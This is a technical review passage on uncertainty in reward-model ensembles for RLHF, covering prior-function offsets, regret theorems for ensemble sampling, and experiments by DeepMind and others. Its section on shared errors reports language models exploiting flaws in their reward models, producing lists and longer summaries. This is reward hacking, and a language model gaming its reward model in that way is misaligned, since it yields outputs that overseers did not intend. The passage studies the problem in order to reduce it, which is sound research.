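Pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. If a member's prior function adds the same offset to the rewards of all answers to a prompt, the loss doesn't change, so training doesn't correct the offset. The offset doesn't affect which answer the member prefers, but it does affect any measure of uncertainty based on raw rewards.

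Suppose one ensemble member gives two answers rewards of 10 and 9, and another gives them −3 and −4. Both predict that the first answer will win 73% of the time, yet the standard deviation of each answer's reward across the two members is 9.2. If we build an interval of one standard deviation around each answer's mean reward and combine the extremes, the first answer's probability of winning ranges from almost 0 to almost 1.

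*RewardUQ* addresses this with a second penalty, on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which keeps rewards centred near zero. It calls this a crucial step that researchers often overlook. Another option is to measure the spread of a quantity that doesn't depend on the offset. Asghari and colleagues choose pairs by the variance across members of the predicted probability that one answer wins, and any offset cancels in that probability.

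Offsets can also hide the differences in disagreement that pessimism relies on. Suppose the members' disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.5 for one answer and 2 for another, and each member also has an independent offset with a standard deviation of 10. The raw standard deviations are then 10.01 and 10.20, so a penalty based on them barely distinguishes the two answers. Subtracting the reward of a fixed reference answer to the same prompt would remove the offset but add the members' uncertainty about the reference answer.

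### When raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats every choice as an independent random draw with the same reward gap, but real disagreement may come mainly from differences between people. Dwaracherla and colleagues argue this about the simulated raters in their language-model experiments, where asking the same question twice gives the same answer only about 62% of the time on average. For a single pair, that rate means 74.5% of choices favour one answer. The researchers think one person would rarely be so inconsistent, so they interpret the labels as coming from a pool of raters.

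Five wins for A are stronger evidence about the rater pool when they come from five raters than when they come from one. If five different raters each prefer A, the Laplace variance is 0.526. If one perfectly consistent rater judges the same pair five times, the last four answers give no new information about the pool, so the variance should be 0.806, as after a single win. An ensemble that treats those five choices as independent is too confident. Giving all of a rater's choices one shared random weight would at least keep the weights from varying as if repeated answers were separate evidence.

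Even if each rater is consistent, their pooled preferences may not fit any reward function. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 67% of the votes. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. As comparisons accumulate, the posterior narrows around that fit, and the ensemble members converge on predicting 50% for every pair. Their spread measures uncertainty about which reward function fits best, so it can't be used to detect that none of them fits the preferences.

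Some recent models relax these assumptions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single reward, and shows that the Bradley–Terry model follows under particular assumptions about those distributions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one random variable for the ambiguity in people's preferences and another for uncertainty about the last-layer weights. A randomized prior function represents only uncertainty about the weights, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry ensemble represents the ambiguity in preferences only through the logistic curve.

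If the model is wrong, it is less clear that a bootstrap should match the posterior. Lyddon and colleagues show that the two generally have different covariances in that case, even with unlimited data. They also show that the weighted likelihood bootstrap samples exactly from a different posterior, over the parameters that best fit the unknown distribution of choices. They cite Müller (2013), where the bootstrap's covariance can lead to better decisions than the misspecified posterior's. But *Introducing prior information in Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap with applications to model misspecification* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a posterior with the likelihood raised to a suitable power has lower risk than the bootstrap in large samples.

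### Errors in a shared backbone

All the repairs so far concern how the members respond to the labels. In many reward-model ensembles, the members also share a backbone, the large pretrained part of the network that turns a prompt and answer into a list of features. Each member is a small head that turns those features into a reward. Dwaracherla and colleagues keep the backbone fixed. Asghari and colleagues train it through a separate head that gives the main reward estimate, but all 100 ensemble members receive the same features.

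If the backbone gives two answers identical features, every head gives them identical rewards, and so does every prior function, because it reads the same features. Every member of the ensemble therefore predicts a reward gap of zero, however many members there are and however large the prior scale is. For a linear head with unit prior variance, the prior standard deviation of the gap equals the distance between the two feature vectors. A distance of 0.01 allows almost no disagreement between members, even before training.

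In the earlier example with English and French answers, the languages had separate features, so three scores for English answers left the variance for French at 1. If the backbone mapped both languages to the same feature, those scores would reduce the variance for French to 0.25 as well. That posterior is correct if quality is the same in both languages, but otherwise every ensemble member makes the same mistake of applying the English scores to French answers.

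When the features are also uncertain, the total variance of a reward is the average variance given the features plus the variance of the mean prediction as the features change. An ensemble of heads estimates the first term for one set of features and leaves out the second. A last-layer Laplace approximation does the same, so even an exact posterior for the head can be overconfident about the reward. *RewardUQ* found that both kinds of method depended strongly on which pretrained model supplied the features. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work.

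## Whether regret guarantees reach nonlinear rewards and preference feedback

If low regret only requires enough optimism, an ensemble of reward models could explore well without approximating the posterior well. But the regret bounds of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$ over $n$ rounds assume that rewards are linear in $d$ known features and that feedback is a noisy number. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2025) relaxes the linearity assumption and proves regret bounds for two forms of ensemble sampling. GLM-ES is for rewards whose expected value is a known nonlinear function of a linear combination of the features, and Neural-ES is for rewards modeled by neural networks.

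### GLM-ES

In a generalised linear model (GLM), an action with features $X$ has expected reward $\mu(X^\top\theta^*)$, where the link function $\mu$ is known and increasing. With the logistic function as the link, the model covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a visitor clicks on an advert. After $t$ rounds, member $j$ of GLM-ES minimises

$$\sum_{i\le t}\Big(b(X_i^\top\theta) - (Y_i+\xi_i^j)\,X_i^\top\theta\Big) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta-a^j\|^2,$$

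where $b$ is a function whose derivative is $\mu$, $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty and $a^j$ is a random anchor. The noise $\xi_i^j$ has standard deviation $s$, and the member keeps it from round to round.

The same loss fixed the preference ensemble in the five-win example, where Gaussian noise also entered through a linear term. The noise there matched the precision of each comparison, so its standard deviation never exceeded 0.5. GLM-ES adds noise with a standard deviation on the order of $\sqrt{d\log n}$ to labels of 0 or 1. For 20 features and 10,000 rounds, that is about 14 before constants.

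So much noise causes a difficulty that linear models don't have. The curvature of a linear model's loss is the same everywhere, but with a nonlinear link it depends on the weights. A large perturbation moves a member to a region where the proof's approximation of the curvature is poor, and the resulting error can cancel the optimism that the noise was meant to create. GLM-ES therefore begins with a warm-up, which spreads its rounds over the actions so as to minimise the largest remaining uncertainty about any of them. Making the approximation accurate enough takes on the order of $d^4(\log n)^3$ rounds. Each one can cost the full difference between the best and worst actions, so the total regret is of order

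$$d^{3/2}\sqrt n + d^4,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. With 20 features, the second term is 160,000, and it dominates until about 3.2 million rounds.

Hwang and Oh list the second term as $d^{9/2}$ in their comparison of results, which matches the first version of Sun and colleagues' paper. The current version improves it to $d^4$.

The current version also allows a choice between two ensemble sizes. One proof needs on the order of $K\log n$ members for $K$ actions, and another needs $2000\,d\log(n/\delta)$, as in the linear case. The second proof uses the Brownian-motion argument of Janz and colleagues, who had left open whether it extends to nonlinear settings. It does extend, because each new noise value still multiplies a feature vector that the learner has already chosen, so all the members' paths follow the same time scale.

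The theorem assumes that the link function's slope stays above a positive constant for every possible score. This is a problem for preference data because the logistic function flattens at both ends. A designer could restrict the scores to a bounded range, although GLM-ES as described searches over all weight vectors. Even with bounded scores, the warm-up length that suffices for the proof grows with the seventh power of the inverse of the smallest slope, so halving that slope makes the sufficient warm-up about 128 times as long.

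### What the experiments test

Sun and colleagues tested linear, logistic and neural versions of ensemble sampling on artificial problems with 50 actions, 20 features and 10,000 rounds. Its regret was similar to or lower than that of the competing algorithms. Neural-ES also chose actions with much less computation than Neural-TS and Neural-UCB, which estimate a confidence range for every action.

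The experiments used settings far from those in the theorems. According to the first version, GLM-ES used ten members and 500 rounds of warm-up. With $\delta=0.01$, the theorem's condition in terms of $K$ would require about 148,000 members, and the warm-up would have to be longer than the whole experiment. The label perturbations had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the reward noise, so they were too small even for posterior sampling, let alone for the inflated sampling that the proof analyses. Low regret under these conditions may mean that the test problems needed little exploration.

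The learner in the logistic experiment received the logistic function's value plus Gaussian noise, so that experiment didn't use yes-or-no labels either. A numerical measurement like this reveals more than a single choice would.

The ensemble size and noise in the theorems depend on $n$, which a designer may not know in advance. Sun and colleagues therefore restart the algorithm with new settings each time the number of rounds has grown by a factor of about 2.6. This raises the regret bound by a factor of at most 3.3, but each restart discards the data. They also test a version of GLM-ES that avoids restarts.

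### Neural-ES and the effective dimension

In Neural-ES, each member is a neural network trained on perturbed rewards, using squared error plus a penalty for moving away from its starting weights. In the current version, all members share the same starting weights, so the algorithm has no randomized prior function and the members differ only because of the noise added to their rewards. Because they would make identical predictions for an action the learner had never tried, the warm-up takes each of the $K$ actions once.

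The regret bound is $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt n$, again without logarithmic factors. The number of features has given way to an effective dimension,

$$\tilde d = \frac{\log\det(I + n\,\Theta/\rho)}{\log(1+nK/\rho)},$$

where $\Theta$ is the $K\times K$ matrix of neural tangent kernel values between the actions. The first version claimed a bound of $\tilde d\sqrt n$, which would have matched the known results for Neural-TS and Neural-UCB. The current bound is larger than theirs by a factor of $\sqrt{\tilde d}$.

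The effective dimension $\tilde d$ counts the directions in which the network's gradients differ noticeably between actions. Suppose $\rho=1$ and every action has a kernel value of 1 with itself. If the actions fall into five groups, with nearly identical gradients within a group and unrelated gradients between groups, then $\tilde d$ stays below 5 no matter how many actions there are. If all the actions have unrelated gradients, $\tilde d$ approaches $K$ as the number of rounds grows. The table gives the results for 10,000 rounds.

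| Actions | Effective dimension $\tilde d$ | $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50, in five groups | 4.4 | 920 |
| 50, all unrelated | 35 | 20,800 |
| 10,000, in five groups | 4.6 | 970 |
| 10,000, all unrelated | 5,000 | 35 million |

With rewards between 0 and 1, regret over 10,000 rounds can't exceed 10,000, so the current bound is informative only when the actions form groups. The first version's bound, $\tilde d\sqrt n$, would have been informative even for 50 unrelated actions, at about 3,500. In general, the current bound grows more slowly than $n$ only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}$.

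The last row describes a learner that meets a new, unrelated action in every round. In that case $\tilde d$ is about $n/2$, and the warm-up alone would use up the whole run. A language model that writes new answers to new prompts is in a similar position unless its answers have much in common. The theorem doesn't directly cover such a model, because it assumes a fixed list of actions.

### A linear bound in gradient features

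The bound for Neural-ES is essentially the linear bound with the network's initial gradients as features, because a wide enough network trains like a linear model in those gradients. If the list of actions is finite and $\Theta$ is invertible, this linear model can fit any set of rewards exactly. The theorem therefore requires no assumption about the form of the reward function.

However, some reward functions need much longer weight vectors than others. Sun and colleagues measure this by $\sqrt{2h^\top\Theta^{-1}h}$, where $h$ lists the true rewards. For two actions with rewards 0 and 1, the measure is 1.4 if their gradients are unrelated. It rises to 10 if their kernel value is 0.99, because the network must predict very different rewards for actions with nearly the same gradients. A small $\tilde d$ therefore helps only if actions with similar gradients also have similar rewards.

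A network that learns features could do better, for instance by discovering that an apparently minor difference between two answers determines their quality. The theorem doesn't cover this improvement because it assumes the features are fixed before the first observation. It also doesn't rule out that feature learning makes exploration worse, by causing every ensemble member to ignore a distinction that later matters.

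Sun and colleagues describe the required width as highly conservative. The first version's experiments used three-layer networks with only 20 units per layer, and a later test found limited benefit from wider networks. Training can considerably change the features of networks this narrow. The results support the algorithm, but they don't show that the linear approximation explains its success.

### Why a preference is not a reward

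A Bradley–Terry choice between two answers with features $\phi(y)$ and $\phi(y')$ fits the generalised linear model, with $X=\phi(y)-\phi(y')$ and $\mu$ the logistic function. A designer could therefore run GLM-ES on comparisons by treating each ordered pair of answers as an action. But the GLM-ES theorem bounds regret in the expected label, which is the probability that the first answer wins.

Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The pair with the highest expected label is A against C, which A wins 88% of the time. A learner with no regret in the theorem's sense would show that pair forever, even though C is the worst answer.

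Research on dueling bandits, in which a learner picks two actions and observes which one wins, defines regret by the rewards of those actions. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) gives the two usual definitions. Average regret is the best reward minus the mean of the two shown, and weak regret is the best reward minus the higher of the two. If A is the best action and C's reward is 2 lower, showing A against C gives an average regret of 1 and a weak regret of 0. Showing A against itself makes both regrets zero, but the resulting label is random and gives the learner no information.

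The theorem does apply in one special case, where every comparison includes the same reference answer. Each other answer is then an ordinary action whose reward is its probability of beating the reference. For a fixed prompt, a finite list of answers and a bounded range of scores, the GLM-ES bound limits how much winning probability the learner loses. But if the reference is worse than the best answer, including it in every comparison makes regret, averaged over the two answers, grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

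Winning probability also distinguishes poorly between good answers when the reference is weak. An answer 5 points above the reference wins 99.3% of the time, and one 6 points above it wins 99.8%. Showing the worse of the two loses 1 point of reward but only 0.004 in winning probability.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the probability that an answer beats one from a second language model that changes during training. Its method adds an exploration bonus for answer pairs whose features past comparisons have covered poorly, and doesn't use random models. The theory still assumes that the reward is linear in known features. Its confidence range is inversely proportional to the smallest slope of the logistic function, so reward gaps of up to 5 widen it by a factor of about 150. In practice,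 the features come from the last layer of a frozen language model.

### Randomised methods for preferences

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the earliest of the main guarantees for randomised methods. In each round, the learner samples two policies, acts on both, and asks which resulting trajectory is better. To obtain each policy, it draws a model of the environment and a model of the rewards from their posteriors, then finds the best policy under those models. Each preference compares whole sequences of actions, so the algorithm must also infer how individual steps contributed. The guarantee is for long-run Bayesian regret and applies when the rewards are modelled with linear regression.

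*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) proves regret of order $d\sqrt n$ for linear contextual dueling bandits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) reports the same order for an earlier method by Bengs and colleagues. It also cites a refinement by Di and colleagues, which replaces $n$ with the sum of the variances of the observed preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this tightens the bound when one answer is strongly preferred to the other. As the learner settles on two equally good answers, each variance rises to its maximum of 1/4, and the refinement improves the bound by only a constant factor.

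Li and colleagues sample from a posterior altered by a "Feel-Good" term, which gives extra weight to models that predict high rewards. For example, if a reward $g$ has a Gaussian posterior with variance $v$, multiplying its density by $e^{\eta g}$ raises the mean by $\eta v$ and leaves the variance unchanged. This makes the learner optimistic without widening the spread, whereas inflation widens it in every direction. Their result supports the view that guarantees depend on optimism, although the algorithm needs accurate samples from the altered posterior. The proof also relies on choosing the two answers independently. An ensemble could do that by picking two members at random, but its members would only approximate the distribution that the proof requires.

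Wu and Sun's *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) gives a near-optimal frequentist regret bound for reinforcement learning where the rewards and the environment's transitions are linear in known features. The algorithm redraws its noise as it learns and limits the number of preference queries by choosing when to make them. For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun use a form of Thompson sampling and bound its Bayesian regret. That version assumes a procedure for sampling from the posterior, which a deep ensemble is supposed to provide.

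*Neural Dueling Bandits* allows an unknown nonlinear reward and includes a Thompson sampling algorithm with a regret guarantee. Like Neural-ES, it relies on the linear approximation of a wide network. The algorithm makes new random draws each round rather than maintaining an ensemble.

### Randomized least-squares value iteration

Randomized priors for reinforcement learning grew out of randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), a linear algorithm with its own guarantees that Osband, Van Roy and Wen published in 2016. Before each episode, RLSVI adds new Gaussian noise to its recorded data and fits a value function for the last step. It then works backwards to the first step, using the fitted values from each step as part of the labels for the step before. It acts on the resulting value functions for one episode, then discards the noise.

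Osband, Van Roy and Wen bounded expected regret for problems with a small table of states. Russo proved a frequentist bound for the same setting in 2019. For value functions that are linear in $d$ features, Zanette and colleagues proved a frequentist bound of order $d^2H^2\sqrt T$ in 2020, where $H$ is the episode length and $T$ is the total number of steps. These proofs again depend on the random value functions being optimistic often enough and on redrawing the noise every episode.

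In 2021, Ishfaq and colleagues extended the approach to general function classes. Their algorithm fits several models to freshly perturbed data and uses the highest prediction. Its regret grows with $\sqrt T$ and with the eluder dimension of the class, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which functions that nearly agree on the earlier inputs can still differ on each new one. For linear functions, this dimension is about $d$.

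For neural networks it can be enormous. Consider a single unit that outputs $\max(0,\,w^\top x-0.9)$, where $w$ and $x$ have length 1. The output is zero unless $x$ lies within about 26 degrees of $w$. In 100 dimensions, more than ten billion such regions fit without overlapping, and any one of them could contain the only positive rewards. A learner that has tried a billion of them and seen only zeros has ruled out less than a tenth. No algorithm can guarantee low regret here in a realistic number of rounds, so a useful theorem for networks must restrict the reward function.

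| Method | Feedback | Random draws | Reward or value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-ES, Sun and colleagues | Number or yes/no | Finite ensemble | Known link, fixed features |
| Neural-ES, Sun and colleagues | Number | Finite ensemble | Wide network, fixed gradient features |
| *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Preference | Fresh | Linear |
| Li and colleagues | Preference | Fresh | Linear |
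| Wu and Sun | Preference | Fresh | Linear, or nonlinear with a posterior sampler |
| *Neural Dueling Bandits* | Preference | Fresh | Wide network, fixed gradient features |
| RLSVI and extensions | Number | Fresh | Table, linear, or small eluder dimension |

None of these results covers a finite ensemble that chooses both answers and learns from preferences.

### The missing theorem

A theorem for deep reward ensembles would have to cover members that keep their noise, train on comparisons and change their features as they learn. It would have to show that, in every round, a constant share of the members overestimates how much better the best answer is than the one it is compared with. It would then have to bound the regret from both answers shown, with an ensemble whose size doesn't depend on the number of possible answers.

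The regret guarantee assumes fixed features shared by all members, which makes it hard to extend to members that learn their own. In GLM-ES, the noise $\xi_t^j$ multiplies the feature vector $X_t$, which the learner chose before drawing the noise. If member $j$ learns its own features $\phi_j$, the noise multiplies $\phi_j(X_t)$, and later training changes $\phi_j$ in response to that same noise. The accumulated noise is then no longer a sum of Gaussian terms, each with a multiplier chosen independently of the noise it multiplies. As with a bootstrap, the members' paths also no longer share a common clock.

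Freezing the language model and training only linear heads would satisfy the assumption, but neither Dwaracherla and colleagues nor Asghari and colleagues do both.

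## What experiments on language-model reward ensembles show

No theorem covers a deep reward ensemble that learns from comparisons, so the case for using one depends on experiments. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the most favourable result. They built randomized prior functions into the reward model of a complete RLHF system, which needed about a tenth as many choices as a conventional one. It is hard to tell how much of that reduction came from the prior functions.

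### A tenfold saving in choices

Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model that had been pretrained and then fine-tuned on example answers. For each of up to 200,000 training prompts, the model wrote several answers, and a simulated annotator chose between two of them. The annotator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on human feedback. It scored both answers and chose one at random, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by the scores.

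The same simulator measured success. On 1,000 new prompts, it gave the probability of preferring the trained model's answer to the original model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. The study compared four procedures:

- Offline training collects every choice using answers from the original model, fits the reward model, and then trains the language model.
- Periodic training starts again after every 400 batches of 64 choices, using the latest language model to write new answers.
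- Online training updates both models after every batch. For each prompt, it generates 16 answers and asks about two of them at random.
- Information-directed exploration is online training in which an ensemble selects the two answers.

In the last procedure, a copy of the Gemma network turns each prompt and answer into features, and one head with two hidden layers of 1,024 units computes the main reward estimate from them. Each of the 100 ensemble members sums the outputs of a fixed prior network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a trainable network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Together, all these heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

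Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. Every ensemble member predicts the probability that the first answer in each pair will win, and the system collects a choice for the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this procedure matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000.

### How much the ensemble contributes

The two systems behind the tenfold figure differ in more than how they treat uncertainty. Online training without an ensemble also did much better than offline training. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring enormous gains, but they quantify only the combined gain.

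Part of the improvement comes from a change to how the language model learns, which is unrelated to the ensemble. In earlier online systems, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevent this by adding a small positive constant $\epsilon$ to each training signal. If the reward model gives an answer a probability $p$ of beating its rival, the signal for that answer is $p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$, and the signal for the rival is $\tfrac12-p+\epsilon$. The two signals would cancel without $\epsilon$, so adding it trains the language model to make the two answers slightly more likely overall.

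Comparing online training with and without the ensemble gives a better idea of what uncertainty adds, but the choice of pair also affects the language model directly, because the online algorithm trains it on the two answers that the annotator compared. A more varied pair could therefore help the language model even if it didn't improve the reward model any further.

The study also does not report a run without the prior networks. The trainable networks start from different random weights, so they would disagree somewhat anyway. An ordinary ensemble of 100 heads might have found equally useful pairs.

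One of the study's examples suggests another missing control, a simple rule that picks the two answers with the most distant features. The prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The ensemble's predictions vary least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral." Asghari and colleagues produced this example with the initial reward model, before it had learned from any choices. The disagreement at that stage depends only on the random networks and on how differently the backbone represents the two answers, so the simple rule might make much the same choice.

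### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would match offline training on a billion. They fit the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rate after $n$ choices, with $a$ and $b$ as adjustable constants. In round numbers, going from 20,000 choices to a million would raise the equivalent number of offline choices from 200,000 to a billion. A fiftyfold increase for one method thus corresponds to a 5,000-fold increase for the other, which requires $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as there were training prompts.

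The formula allows both win rates to approach 100%. In experiments by the same group two years earlier, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. Any limit below 100% would make the projected ratio unreliable. If offline training levelled off at 80% and exploration at 85%, no number of offline choices would be enough to reach 85%. If exploration levelled off while offline training kept improving, the gain would shrink.

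### What the variance rule can test

Picking the pair with the highest variance requires the ensemble to rank pairs well by uncertainty, but the overall scale of its spread hardly matters. If we doubled every member's deviation from the average reward gap, most variances would rise by a similar factor and the system would ask about nearly the same pairs. Success with this rule is therefore little evidence that the spread matches a posterior, or for the regret guarantees, which concern learners that act on one randomly chosen, sufficiently optimistic member.

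Errors that affect some pairs more than others can change which pair the rule selects. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 study describes adding label noise, and leaving it out can have this effect in a linear model. In the earlier example, three scores for English answers raised the posterior precision for English to 4 and left it at 1 for French. Suppose the features of two English answers differ by 3 and those of two French answers by 1. Under the exact posterior, the variance of the reward gap is $9/4=2.25$ for the English pair and 1 for the French pair, so the rule selects the English pair. If only the prior draws vary between ensemble members, the variances are $9/16\approx0.56$ and 1, so the rule selects the French pair.

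The variance rule also favours pairs with similar predicted rewards. For small disagreements, the standard deviation of the predicted probability is roughly $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$ times that of the reward gap $g$. This factor is 0.25 when the gap is zero and about 0.045 when it is 3. Ensemble members must therefore disagree about 5.5 times as much over the reward gap when it is 3 as when it is zero for the two pairs to rank equally.

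The prior functions keep their weights, but training the main reward head changes the features they receive. A prior function's contribution to the reward for a given answer can therefore drift during training. This is another departure from the linear case, where the exact results assume that the contribution stays fixed.

### Thompson sampling in the earlier study

The 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues did compare the variance rule with a form of Thompson sampling. Gemini Nano, a small language model that stayed fixed throughout, wrote 100 answers to each prompt. One of four rules then picked two of them for a simulated annotator based on Gemini Pro:

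- Passive exploration simply took two answers from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration used a single reward model and favoured answers with high scores.
- Infomax chose the pair with the highest variance in predicted choice probability across an ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling picked one ensemble member at random and took its favourite answer, then kept drawing members until one preferred a different answer. After 30 unsuccessful draws, it chose the second answer at random.

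In the evaluation, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the simulator compared that answer with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate, averaged over five random seeds. With about 3,000 queries, it matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about answers already identifiable as poor.

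Boltzmann exploration was the best of the methods that used only one reward model, so double Thompson sampling's lead over it suggests that uncertainty estimates were useful. The researchers also tracked one prompt for which the simulator preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. Both methods at some point favoured the second answer. The ensemble's confidence interval still allowed for the first to be better, and double Thompson sampling eventually corrected its mistake, while Boltzmann exploration did not. This is only one prompt, but it illustrates how uncertainty estimates can help.

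One possible reason the group returned to the variance rule in 2026 is that the language model now improved during the experiment. Most of its 16 answers may have been good enough to be worth learning about, unlike most of the 100 answers from a model that never changed. Asghari and colleagues report no run with Thompson sampling that could test this explanation.

Double Thompson sampling also depends less on exact posterior probabilities than its name suggests. Suppose nine of the ten members rank answer A highest and one ranks B highest. If the first draw gives A, the chance that at least one of the next 30 draws gives B is $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. The annotator will then almost always see both answers, although the ensemble gives B only a 10% chance of being best. Whether the annotator sees B depends mainly on whether at least one member ranks it highest, which is closer to the argument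 from optimism than to the argument from posterior accuracy.

Dwaracherla and colleagues separately checked the quality of the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. After 40,000 queries, the ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble's joint predictions were much better. This matches the Neural Testbed results for ensembles with prior functions and supports the view that such ensembles approximate a posterior. But a single network doesn't represent epistemic uncertainty, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of anchoring the members to random weights from the benefit of having ten networks.

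### When disagreement did not help

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found no benefit from a similar idea. Gleave and Irving trained each ensemble member by giving a pretrained language model a new random final layer and fine-tuning the whole network on people's choices between summaries. They also used a bootstrap that randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2. Their ensembles had no prior functions.

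Gleave and Irving tested three rules for selecting comparisons: a version of Thompson sampling, the variance rule, and a rule that picked the comparison whose outcome was hardest to predict. The learner selected 4,096 comparisons from an existing collection of about 93,000, each time choosing one from 16 random candidates. With a language model of 417 million parameters, none of the rules made the reward model significantly more accurate than random selection did.

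To find out why, they replaced the human labels with those of another reward model, whose exact probabilities they knew. They could then measure how wrong the ensemble was on each comparison and check whether its members disagreed more when it was more wrong. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with three members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. The bootstrap made no significant difference. They concluded that the uncertainty estimates were poor, probably because all the members started from the same pretrained model and stayed close to it.

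A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence against the ensemble than it looks, because even an exact posterior doesn't determine how large each error will be. If the standard deviation is 1, the error may well be 0.1 or 2. Suppose the posterior standard deviation varies between comparisons, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of 1.65 of the median. If every error is a Gaussian draw with that standard deviation, the rank correlation between the posterior variance and the squared error is only about 0.45. A more informative check would be whether the errors are as large, on average, as the ensemble's spread implies.

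If uncertainty varied this little, choosing comparisons carefully would also bring little benefit. The queries could then have failed partly because of the task, not just the ensemble, and Gleave and Irving acknowledge that random selection may be hard to beat on summaries. They also note that writing new pairs, as both DeepMind systems did, could give a learner more informative comparisons than a fixed collection. The studies also measure success differently, and a reward model can be better at finding the best of 100 answers without being more accurate on typical pairs.

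### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the suspicion about shared pretraining. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks. They could then compare ensembles of five reward models from separate pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run.

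On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. But two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. The researchers also used reward models with 3 billion parameters to select summaries, then scored these against the starting language model's summaries with a larger reward model. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from separate runs.

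Separate pretraining helped, but it didn't prevent all the errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to maximise the ensemble's score, about half its dialogue answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more text from the original. A system trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The ensemble's members shared these tendencies, so their disagreement didn't reveal the errors.

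Their results also give little support for pessimism based on the ensemble's spread. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average reward worked slightly better for smaller models on one summarisation task, but the plain average usually did about as well as any other method.

Even an exact posterior could produce the mistake about length. Suppose a reward model is linear in length, and the posterior for the value of each extra 100 characters has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A summary that is 1,000 characters longer then gains 2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting two standard deviations still leaves a gain of 1, and this lower estimate keeps growing with length. The calculation is correct given the model, but the model wrongly assumes that longer is always better. The ensemble would be uncertain about lengths outside the data only if the prior allowed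 the reward to level off or decrease there.

A random prior network may provide uncertainty that grows with distance from the data, depending on its design. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that epistemic neural networks could fail in the same way as their ensembles, because the networks' uncertainty need not grow with distance. In a small regression problem, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) finds that an ensemble and a network with an ordinary multilayer prior both lose their uncertainty between clusters of training points. With a different random prior, uncertainty still grows with distance. The task does not involve language, but the result may apply to the prior networks of Asghari and colleagues, which are also ordinary multilayer networks.

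### Later ensembles and their rivals

Later work also suggests that changes inside the backbone matter. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that adjusted small matrices throughout the language model resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate linear heads. However, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) finds that disagreement between heads is still useful for choosing which examples to label, where it complements the uncertainty in the predicted probability.

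Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, weight the members of an ensemble unequally. Each member scores each step of a chain of reasoning by the probability that it will lead to a correct answer. The labels measure how often continuations from that step succeed, so they contain more information than a single preference. A separate network, trained on held-out examples, estimates how reliable each member is for a given step, and the system gives more reliable members more weight. The labels often come from a stronger language model than the one that will use the rewards, which makes the predictions too high, so the system then shifts weight towards members that predict lower rewards.

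On reasoning problems that include images, this method predicted rewards more accurately and gave better results when the rewards guided a language model's reasoning. An ensemble can therefore be useful even if its members are not equally likely posterior samples. But the final reward is a weighted average of the members' predictions, so if every member overestimates a step's reward, the average is also too high.

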